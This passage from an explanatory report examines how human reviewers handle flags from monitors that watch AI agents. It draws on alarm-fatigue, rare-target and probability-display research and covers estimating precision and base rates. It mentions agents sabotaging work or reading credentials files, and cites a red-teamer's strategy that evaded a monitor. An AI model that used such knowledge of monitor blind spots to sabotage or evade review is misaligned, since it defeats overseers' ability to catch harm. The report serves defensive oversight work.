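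Controllers can watch the aircraft on radar, but reviewers don't normally see the transcripts that the monitor leaves unflagged, so they depend on the monitor much more. The controllers' alerts were also right about half the time, far more often than a typical flag is. Some controllers get much worse alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace to be false. The absence of a cry-wolf effect at 47% is weak evidence of what would happen there.

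### False alarms and missed alarms

Any alert threshold trades false alarms against misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared how the two kinds of error affect people in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). They asked 32 students to track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. Others had an alarm that raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

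False alarms did more damage than missed failures. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for students with a perfect alarm. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm. Their tracking was worse even while the alarm was silent, probably because they no longer trusted it and kept checking the gauge. Students whose alarm missed failures also paid less attention to tracking, but when the alarm sounded, they responded as quickly as students with a perfect alarm.

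Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms made people distrust the alarm when it was silent, so this part of the result is uncertain. An extra second also doesn't matter to someone reading a transcript. The finding that an alarm can leave people worse off than no alarm is more relevant. A company could test for this by having reviewers judge the same transcripts with and without flags.

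### Missing what is rare

The experiments so far mostly test whether people respond to an alarm, but a reviewer who opens a flag and reads it carefully can still miss the harm. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Many later experiments have also found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

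One explanation is that people who almost always answer "nothing here" stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) proposed a simpler explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, that people notice the target but have already pressed the wrong key. They gave half of their 20 participants a key for correcting the previous answer. When 2% of images contained a target, participants with the key missed 10% of targets and those without it missed 31%.

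Fleck and Mitroff doubted that radiologists would have the same problem, because participants in their study answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this with breast cancer specialists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. With these added, about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%.

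In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to people who expected to find them. The comparison is imperfect because the setting changed as well as the share of cases with cancer. Still, Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

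Mistakes in AI review are unlikely to come from pressing the wrong key, because a reviewer may spend many minutes on a transcript. The tendency to demand stronger evidence of something rare doesn't depend on speed or on images, so this part of the effect should carry over to text. The relevant rate is how often reviewers find harm in the flags they read, which is the monitor's precision, not the base rate. In the running example, precision is 7.4% for the whole queue but only 0.6% for flags just inside the threshold.

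Particular kinds of harm can be rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a game where players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some players may have missed the rarest items because they didn't know them well. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees overeager agents delete files could become good at spotting that and still miss deliberate sabotage.

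### The closest existing job

Analysts in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, work much like reviewers of AI alerts: they receive alerts from software and read records to find out what happened. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed such analysts about false alarms for *99% False Positives* (2022). Many of the alarms were benign triggers, meaning that the software had correctly detected activity that turned out to be legitimate. An employee testing an AI agent's defences would produce the same kind of alert. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that making alarms easier to interpret would reduce burnout and help analysts make better decisions.

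*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the alert volume at one centre, which protects a supercomputing facility in Illinois. Its software produced 115 million alerts in four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. The centre's incident reports list 227 real attacks over 20 years, about 11 a year, so there were probably millions of alerts for every attack. At that ratio, overload becomes a problem for reviewers long before they lose trust in the alerts.

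Surveys of analysts describe burnout but rarely measure mistakes. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports on a survey in which security workers said that false alarms were wearing them out and letting real threats through. Vectra, which conducted the survey, sells threat-detection software and so has a commercial interest in that answer. The survey also recorded workers' impressions rather than counting missed attacks.

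### Telling the problems apart

Asking reviewers whether they feel fatigued may not help. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one hospital worker said that useless alerts caused no fatigue because staff had stopped relying on them. A survey could count that person as doing well. Review queue records are more informative, and each problem should leave a different pattern in them.

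| Problem | Likely pattern in the records | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Reviewers leave more flags unopened when the queue is long and catch up when it is short. | Fewer flags or more reviewers |
| Cry-wolf effect | Reviewers dismiss flags faster after a run of false alarms, even when the queue is short. | Higher precision and quick access to the evidence |
| Probability matching | Reviewers open about as large a share of flags as turn out to be harmful, with little regard to which look worst. | A firm rule about which flags to open |
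| Low-prevalence effect | Reviewers read harmful transcripts in full and still dismiss them. | A larger share of harmful cases among the flags they read, or a second reader |

These patterns can have innocent explanations. A reviewer may dismiss flags faster after a month because they have learned to recognise a common false alarm. To tell skill from carelessness, the company has to find out which dismissals were wrong, for example by placing known harmful cases in the queue.

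### Do the remedies work?

The obvious remedy is to remove useless alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that did this with its drug warnings and saw pharmacists' override rate fall from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen that much without pharmacists paying more attention. Suppose they accept 70 of 1,000 warnings, and the hospital then removes 500 that they always overrode. They still accept the same 70, now out of 500, so the override rate falls from 93% to 86%. The pharmacists would save time, but patients would be no safer unless the pharmacists used that time well.

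Training can change how people respond to alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses received a manual on handling alarms. Effective responses, in which a nurse checked the alarm and dealt with its cause, rose from 38.9% to 46.9% of alarms. Nurses still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half of the alarms, and a better response rate doesn't by itself show that fewer patients came to harm.

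Hospitals can also tailor alarm limits to each patient, so that a monitor doesn't keep sounding for a heart rate that is normal for that person. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* that nurses may not adjust the limits because they are busy and already have alarm fatigue. A company shouldn't expect overloaded reviewers to tune its monitors either.

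Drew and colleagues recommend adjustable delays for some alarms, so that a brief spike doesn't set them off. They base this on their recordings, not on a trial. Delays would do little harm in AI review that happens after the agent has finished, because the monitor can process the whole transcript before it raises a flag. If the agent is still working, a delay could give it time to do damage.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reviews three newer ideas for medication alerts: sorting alerts by severity, requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding serious ones, and training software to suppress alerts based on each prescriber's past responses. All three have looked feasible, but only in single-site studies.

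If nobody addresses repeated false alarms, staff may find their own remedy. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mostly negative effects in 30 of them. Some hospitals switched alarms off because nurses had previously been unable to cope with them.

Cutting an AI monitor's flags could in principle help reviewers find more harmful cases, even though some harmful cases would never reach them. In the earlier table of flags sorted by p-value, about 906 of the 1,080 flags lie just inside the threshold, and about six of those are harmful. Removing them would leave 174 flags, 74 of them harmful, and raise precision from 7.4% to 43%. If reviewers missed 16% of harmful cases in the full queue and 7% in the shorter one, roughly as in Wolfe's experiment, they would find 69 with the shorter queue instead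 of 67, with about a sixth of the reading. The gain of two cases means little, because those miss rates come from quick searches of images and few monitors separate harmful from harmless transcripts this well, but the saving in reading time is much more certain.

Filtering flags with software trained on past dismissals would be a riskier way to shorten the queue. A filter trained on the dismissals that Anthropic later found to be wrong would have learned to hide similar flags, and reviewers could not have corrected the mistake. A company that uses such a filter should keep sending reviewers a random sample of the flags the filter removes.

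## Does showing a probability improve decisions?

A company can also leave the queue as it is and tell reviewers how likely each flag is to be right. Engineers call an alert that does this a likelihood alarm. It has several levels rather than just on and off, and alerts at the higher levels are right more often.

### Alarms with several levels

*Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested the idea. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a screen indicated a "signal" or nothing. To help with the judgement, they received either a plain alarm from a simulated monitor or one of four levels of likelihood, given as colours or spoken phrases. Two of the four levels were for cases where a plain alarm would not have sounded. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their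 mental load.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) used the simulated chemical plant described earlier, where an alarm warns of faulty containers. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) summarises the results. The plain alarm was right 43% of the time, and students acted on about 70% of its alerts. The graded alarm split the same alerts into yellow warnings, which were right 29% of the time, and red alarms, which were right 88% of the time. Students acted on 31% of the yellow warnings and 99% of the red alarms.

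Those percentages imply that, out of every 100 alerts, students with the plain alarm would have acted on about 30 of the 43 true alerts and 40 of the 57 false ones. With the graded alarm, they would have acted on about 28 true alerts and 20 false ones. The graded alarm halved the needless repairs, but students still missed about as many faulty containers, because they ignored most of the yellow warnings and about half of the true alerts were yellow.

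Wiczorek and colleagues found the same pattern in a follow-up with 44 students, which compared a plain alarm with three-level and four-level versions. Students made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels and the most with the plain alarm, but the entire improvement came from fewer needless repairs. With four levels, they acted on all 16 red alarms and 12 of the 18 amber warnings, but they treated yellow almost like green, acting on only one of the 34 yellow warnings.

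If people ignore the lowest level anyway, a company could remove it. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested this by adding a plain alarm with a stricter threshold, which was right 69% of the time. The alarm was designed to miss about a fifth of the faulty containers, but students who used it still missed fewer faults than students with any other system, because they acted on every alarm.

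A strict threshold worked well partly because 30% of the containers were faulty and the students couldn't check an alarm before acting on it. Harmful transcripts are far rarer, and a reviewer can check an alert by opening the transcript. Wiczorek and Manzey found graded alarms most useful when checking was difficult. But St. John and Manes (2002) found that a six-level alarm beat a plain one in a visual search where people could check a location by holding the mouse over it for a second, so levels can help people decide what to check even when checking is easy.

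Likelihood information probably helps most when people are busy. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people who have this information may respond to fewer alarms but are better at picking out the true ones, particularly under a high workload. But Wickens and Colcombe's flying experiment found no advantage for graded alarms.

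### What weather forecasts show

Most of these alarms gave a colour or a phrase, but weather researchers have tested actual probabilities. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) also varied the number of false alarms. They asked students to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

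A decision aid recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% depending on the group. False alarms made up 68% of the recommendations at the 10% threshold and 53% at the 40% threshold. Some students saw only the temperature forecast and the recommendation, while others also saw the chance of freezing.

Showing students the probability improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did. Students who saw neither a recommendation nor a probability made choices with an average expected cost of $1,084 a night, while perfect decisions would have cost $920. With the best threshold, 20%, seeing only the recommendation lowered the expected cost to $1,050, which closed about a fifth of that gap. Seeing the probability as well lowered it to $991, which closed more than half. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% reduced false alarms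 slightly but made no significant difference to decisions or compliance.

This result is encouraging for review queues, but the experiment covered a narrow range of false-alarm levels. The recommendations students received were wrong 53% to 68% of the time, while 93% of the flags in the running example are false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn also found that students with the most false alarms made the worst decisions, so a queue that shows probabilities still needs good precision.

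Seeing a probability can make people too relaxed about rare events. In another version of the task, the same researchers added one night with a chance of extreme cold, which required a special treatment that was worthwhile if the chance was at least 17%. Some students saw this chance as a percentage, others saw how much higher the odds were than on a typical winter night, and a third group saw only the forecast temperature.

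| Chance of extreme cold | Treated: percentage shown | Treated: relative odds shown | Treated: temperature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (treatment not worthwhile) | 15% | 41% | 28% |
| 17% (worthwhile) | 17% | 65% | 38% |
| 24% (worthwhile) | 18% | 91% | 74% |
| 31% (worthwhile) | 29% | 91% | 83% |

When the chance was 31%, most students who saw that number left the roads untreated, while most who saw only a temperature of 2°F treated them. Far more students acted when they saw relative odds, including many who shouldn't have. Each result comes from about 24 students making one decision, so the percentages of students who acted are rough, but the difference between the formats is very large.

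A reviewer who sees "7.4%" beside a flag could dismiss the flag because harm seems unlikely, even if missing a harmful case would be a hundred times worse than having to read the transcript. Adding a recommended action may help. In an earlier salting experiment, students who saw both a recommendation and a probability made better decisions than students who saw only a temperature, and made fewer errors when the choice was close. Students who saw recommendations without an explanation followed them for about three nights on average before giving up on them, and explaining the reasoning didn't help.

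Reviews of the field are more positive than the extreme-cold result. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 327 studies and found that simple probability forecasts beat single predictions in almost all situations. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), concludes that probabilities generally improve decisions if forecasters present them well. The Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 25 years of research, though the Met Office produces such forecasts itself.

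Ripberger and colleagues note that people are especially likely to misread percentages for rare events, which fits the extreme-cold result. They also found no consistent advantage for counts over percentages, although counts did help in the studies of medical tests. One possible reason is that a weather forecast already gives the probability of the event, so the reader doesn't have to combine it with a base rate. Another is that people have watched the weather all their lives and know what happened after earlier forecasts.

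### Words instead of numbers

A company could label flags "possibly harmful" or "very likely harmful" instead of showing percentages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses similar terms and defines them officially. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%.

Readers don't follow the official definitions of terms such as "very likely". *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) asked people to put numbers on the terms in sentences from an IPCC report. Their answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they had the definitions available. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found similar misreadings in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, the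 vast majority of participants took "very likely" in one sentence to mean around 70%.

People generally read the IPCC's verbal probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. This would cause problems in a review queue, where most probabilities are close to zero. "Very unlikely" covers 0% to 10%, so it would describe both a flag with a 0.6% chance of being harmful and one with a 7.4% chance, and many reviewers would overestimate both probabilities.

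The meaning of a phrase also changes with the subject. In Ripberger and colleagues' example of the severity effect, people who read "a slight chance" of rain as 1% to 5% may read "a slight chance" of a hurricane as 10% to 15%. A reviewer might similarly think "possible sabotage" is more likely than "possible file deletion", even if the monitor gave both the same probability. A "moderate" risk also worries people more if it was previously "low" than if it was previously "high".

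Putting the number directly beside the probability word reduces misinterpretation. In the international study, this doubled the share of readers who interpreted the most extreme terms as the IPCC intended. Budescu (2016) also recommended that IPCC authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)". In a review queue, the probability should be conveyed mainly by the number.

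### When is a displayed probability right?

All this assumes that the probability is worth showing. A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. For example, about 5% of the flags marked 5% should turn out to be harmful. To check this, a company groups past flags by the probability shown to reviewers and finds out what share of each group was harmful. Statisticians call the result a reliability table.

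The table below checks an invented display on the 1,080 flags from the running example. It uses the three groups from the earlier table of p-values and rounds the counts of harmful flags.

| Displayed probability | Flags | Harmful flags expected from the display | Harmful flags found | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 906 | 0.9 | 6 | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 95 | 0.5 | 5 | 5% |
| 99% | 79 | 78 | 69 | 87% |

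This display is overconfident, because its probabilities are closer to 0% and 100% than the outcomes justify. In the middle group, harm is about ten times as common as the displayed probability. But a company that compared only the totals would miss this, because the expected numbers of harmful flags add up to about 80, which matches the actual total.

The constant 7.4% discussed earlier would pass this test, though it can't help anyone choose between flags. To compare the three displays, suppose reviewers lose 1 point for each flag they read and 100 points for each harmful case they leave unread. A flag is then worth reading if its chance of being harmful is above 1%. Suppose also that reviewers follow this rule and recognise every harmful case they read. If the display shows no probability, they read the whole queue, because the average chance of harm is 7.4%, well above 1%.

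| What the alert shows | Flags read | Harmful cases left unread | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 1,080 | 0 | 1,080 |
| 7.4% on every flag | 1,080 | 0 | 1,080 |
| Calibrated: 0.7%, 5% or 87% | 174 | 6 | 774 |
| Overconfident: 0.1%, 0.5% or 99% | 79 | 11 | 1,179 |

The overconfident display is worse than no number. It ranks the flags in the same order as the calibrated one, so the two score equally on any measure of ranking, such as AUROC. The loss comes from the middle group, where reviewers save 95 points by skipping 95 flags but lose 500 by missing five harmful cases.

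Calibration matters less if reviewers can read only a fixed number of flags. A team with time for 79 will read the same 79 with either display. Anthropic's reviewers, who read about 50 of 100,000 flags a week, may be close to this situation. They would still need calibrated probabilities to decide whether 50 is enough, or whether to stop an agent before anyone has read its whole transcript.

### What people do with an AI's confidence

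Many AI systems can attach a confidence level to their advice. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) was an early test of whether showing that level helps. Participants predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw the AI's confidence level relied on the AI more when the level was high and less when it was low, as a designer would want, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

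Knowing that an AI is unsure can help people only if they can do better than the AI. In the income task, people had little to add to the AI's predictions. Reviewers of AI transcripts can sometimes do better, because they can ask an engineer whether an upload was intended. But if the monitor is unsure because the transcript is ambiguous, and reviewers have nobody to ask, showing its uncertainty may change how much they trust the monitor without improving their decisions.

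Later research mostly supports this. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The experiments covered very different tasks, so this doesn't rule out a benefit in some of them, but a company shouldn't assume that adding a percentage will improve reviewers' decisions.

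The most relevant study is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), which showed radiologists an AI's probabilities for various diseases on chest X-rays. On average, the probabilities did not improve diagnoses. They helped when they were close to 0% or 100%, but made diagnoses worse when they were in between. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history improved their diagnoses.

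The radiologists gave the AI's probabilities too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. Reviewers of flagged transcripts can easily make this second mistake. If a monitor scores a transcript highly because the agent read a credentials file, and a reviewer then notices the same file, the reviewer hasn't found a second reason for suspicion.

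Badly calibrated confidence makes decisions worse, and people seldom notice it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues found that most participants couldn't tell when an AI's confidence was miscalibrated. They relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one. Telling them about the problem helped them recognise it, but they then distrusted the AI so much that they ignored good advice. It is therefore better to correct the confidence scores than to warn reviewers about them.

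*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's confidence, and that the effect persisted after the AI was gone. The effect was weaker when people learned immediately whether each decision was right. Reviewers seldom get such feedback, so an overconfident monitor could in time make them overconfident too.

Written explanations also affect trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the wording of the explanation matched the model's own confidence. The models are now old, but the result is about how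 people respond to explanations. A long, fluent summary of a flagged transcript might persuade a reviewer more than the probability printed beside it.

### Does the number replace the reading?

The main objection to showing a probability is that reviewers may anchor on it, meaning they start from the number and adjust too little as they judge the case. A reviewer who sees "2%" may skim the transcript for confirmation that it is harmless, and one who sees "95%" may interpret ordinary work as suspicious.

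Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 45%. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder, but that is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

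The mammogram result seems to conflict with the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The mammogram readers saw a single recommended category, which they could accept without further thought, while the chest X-ray readers saw probabilities they had to combine with their own opinion. That difference might explain the results, but the studies also differed in the task and in how often the AI was wrong. We can't safely predict from these studies whether a reviewer of AI transcripts would trust a percentage too much or too little.

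One remedy is to have people judge the case before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways to make people think first, which were delaying the advice and having people click a button to see it. Together, the three designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than showing the advice with an explanation did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company shouldn't choose a display by asking reviewers which one they like.

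Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's findings may anchor on their own answers. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Some saw its findings immediately, and others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first didn't make them slower.

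Whether reviewers in a queue should judge a transcript before or after seeing the monitor's score depends on which mistakes are more common. If reviewers tend to accept wrong scores, judging first should help. If they tend to dismiss harmful transcripts, judging first could make them less willing to change a "harmless" judgement, even after seeing that the monitor gave a 90% chance of harm. This is more likely with long transcripts, because a reviewer can easily miss the few steps that led to the score.

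Giving reviewers more time may reduce anchoring without hiding the number. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that people who had more time moved further from an AI's suggestion, and proposed allowing more time for cases where the AI's confidence is low. This makes sense for transcripts too, although it wouldn't protect reviewers from a monitor that gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

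A company also can't completely hide the probability from reviewers if it sorts the queue by it. A reviewer who opens the first flag already knows that the monitor gave it one of the highest scores. To get independent judgements, the company would have to mix in transcripts with lower scores and show them all in random order, so reviewers would spend time reading cases that are probably harmless.

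## Where can a trustworthy probability come from when harm is rare?

The examples so far assumed a base rate, usually 0.01%. A company has to estimate it, along with the monitor's false-alarm rate and detection rate. The false-alarm rate can come from ordinary traffic, the detection rate from synthetic harmful transcripts, and the base rate from a random audit, in which people read randomly chosen transcripts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists similar sources: recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic.

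### Estimating the three rates

The false-alarm rate is the easiest to estimate. The company runs the monitor on a week of traffic and divides the number of flags by the number of transcripts. Some flags will be harmful cases, but if 0.01% of transcripts are harmful, counting them all as harmless inflates the rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Anthropic's risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview gives figures of this kind. One monitor flagged 1.2% of internal traffic. Another flagged 0.3%, then 1% after Anthropic switched to a version that reasons before it answers. A company therefore needs a new estimate whenever it changes the monitor.

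The detection rate depends heavily on the test. In the same report, the first monitor caught 96% of one set of transcripts chosen for stealth and 72% of another synthetic set. The newer version of the second monitor caught every synthetic transcript with dangerous or scheming behaviour, but 5 of 7 real ones that Anthropic chose for recklessness or security risk. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitors and found a strategy that the second monitor almost never caught. A company should therefore estimate a separate detection rate for each kind of harm.

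The estimate should also cover the filters after the monitor. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise into a day of traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

The base rate is the hardest of the three to estimate. If it is 0.01%, people would have to read about 100,000 random transcripts to find ten harmful ones, which would take 2,000 weeks at Anthropic's pace of 50 a week.

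An error in the base rate would change the running example's precision of 7.4% far more than an error in the detection rate would. Precision would be between 5.7% and 8.7% if the true detection rate were anywhere from 60% to 95%, but between 0.8% and 19% if the base rate were anywhere from 0.001% to 0.03%.

A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by estimating precision directly, which requires neither a base rate nor a detection rate. It draws 200 flags at random, before any filtering, and has people read them all. If 15 are harmful, precision is probably between 4% and 12%. At 50 readings a week, this takes four weeks.

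The company can then work backwards to the base rate:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{share of transcripts flagged}}{\text{detection rate}}$$

With a precision of 7.5%, 0.108% of transcripts flagged and a detection rate of 80%, the estimated base rate is 0.01%. This estimate covers only the kinds of harm in the detection tests. If the monitor can't detect some form of sabotage and the tests don't include it, the estimate will leave it out.

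### Correcting for the wrong mixture

Many monitors output a probability, which depends on the mix of harmful and harmless transcripts in the training data. Because harmful transcripts are so rare, engineers often train on equal numbers of each. The monitor's probabilities will then be far too high for ordinary traffic.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a correction in 2002, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. If p is the monitor's probability, π the share of harmful examples in training and π′ the share in use, the corrected probability is

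$$p' = \frac{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p}{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p + \frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}\,(1-p)}$$

The calculation is simpler with odds than with probabilities. Dividing the monitor's odds by the odds of harm in the training data gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying that ratio by the odds of harm in real traffic gives the corrected odds. The table shows the result for a monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples.

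| Monitor's output | Corrected for a base rate of 1% | Corrected for a base rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

At a base rate of 0.01%, when the monitor's output rises from 99% to 99.99%, the corrected probability rises from 1% to 50%. Slight overconfidence near the top of the scale therefore causes a very large error in the corrected probability.

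The formula assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless transcripts have changed since training. Transcripts of each kind must still resemble the ones of that kind in the training data. This won't be true if the company has moved the monitor to a team that does unfamiliar work.

Saerens and colleagues also describe a way to estimate an unknown base rate from unlabelled traffic. The company starts with a guess, uses it to correct every output, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new base rate, and repeats until the base rate stops changing. This works reasonably well when both classes are common. When harm is rare, a little unfamiliar harmless work can make the estimate much too high. If one in 1,000 harmless transcripts gets the same score as a harmful one, the procedure will estimate a base rate of about 0.1%, ten times the true figure in the running example.

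### What finding nothing rules out

A random audit will often find no harm at all, but even that puts a limit on how common harm can be. If a share p of transcripts is harmful, the chance that n random draws include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

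Statisticians call this the rule of three. It closely approximates the exact formula, which Gao used to show that a 5% limit requires 59 harmless cases. The rule of three gives 60.

If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen flags and find none harmful, up to 0.3% of flags could still be harmful, or 300 of Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags. If they also read 10,000 random unflagged transcripts and find none harmful, the upper limit for unflagged transcripts is 0.03%. Pistillo and colleagues put the weekly volume at 50 to 100 million transcripts, so the monitor could still be missing 15,000 to 30,000 harmful ones each week. Reading the sample of 10,000 at 50 transcripts a week would take nearly four years.

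These figures are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. The limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n if the audit finds one harmful case, and to about 6.3/n if it finds two.

Anthropic's check of its contractors' conversations, described earlier, illustrates the rule. According to The Next Web, staff read all 62 high-risk transcripts that came neither from Anthropic's own teams nor from red-teaming, plus a random 30 of the 378 from red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result for the 62 has no sampling error because staff read them all. The result for the 30 is still consistent with about 35 concerning transcripts among the 378.

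The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful case they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

An output of 99.99% is hard to verify. Engineers would have to check about 30,000 transcripts with that output and find every one harmful to be 95% sure that at most one in 10,000 such transcripts is harmless.

### Reading more where harm is likely

A company can learn more from the same amount of reading by dividing transcripts by score into groups, called strata, and sampling the high-scoring groups more heavily. The table shows 1,000 readings divided among these groups for the million transcripts in the running example. The number of harmful cases shown for each group is about what a typical audit would find.

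| Group | Transcripts | Read | Harmful cases found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags with p-values below 0.0001 | 174 | 174 | 74 | 74 |
| Other flags | 906 | 302 | 2 | 6 |
| Unflagged, p-values up to 0.01 | 9,006 | 300 | 0 | 0 (at most about 90) |
| All other transcripts | 989,914 | 224 | 0 | 0 (at most about 13,000) |

Each harmful case counts for more if reviewers read only part of its group. They read one in three of the other flags, so the two harmful cases there count as six. The estimated total for all flags is 80, a precision of 7.4%. Allowing for chance in the second row, precision is between about 7.0% and 8.5%. If reviewers had read the same number of flags at random, the range would have been roughly 6% to 9%.

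A simple random sample of 1,000 from the million would most likely have found no harmful cases. The heavier sampling also gives a separate rate for each score range, 43% for the top group and 0.7% for the other flags.

Stratifying does little for the group in the last row of the table, where a typical audit will find nothing and can't rule out thousands of harmful cases. Even if reviewers used all 1,000 readings on that group and found nothing harmful, the upper limit would still be about 3,000 cases. The usual reason to believe the true number is much smaller is that synthetic attacks rarely score that low, but the strength of this evidence depends on how realistic the attacks are.

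This method works only if the company knows each transcript's chance of selection. That chance is unknown for flags that reviewers chose for looking suspicious. In the running example, 69 of the 79 flags with the smallest p-values are harmful, or 87%. A company that applied this rate to all 1,080 flags would estimate 943 harmful cases, almost twelve times the true number. The 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's staff read each week have the same problem, because they are selected using filters and summaries.

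For the manual checks in Anthropic's risk report, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated tests. They chose a substantial minority of these without relying on the monitors' scores, using methods such as random sampling and text search. They reported few important misses. This is reassuring, but only the randomly sampled transcripts could support an estimate of the miss rate, because a text search finds only transcripts that contain the words someone thought to look for.

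The simplest remedy is to review a few randomly chosen flags and unflagged transcripts each week, and to keep those results separate from the rest. Ten random flags a week would produce a sample of about 500 in a year.

### Weak links in the estimates

The ranges above allow for chance but not for errors in the labels or the tests, which may well be larger.

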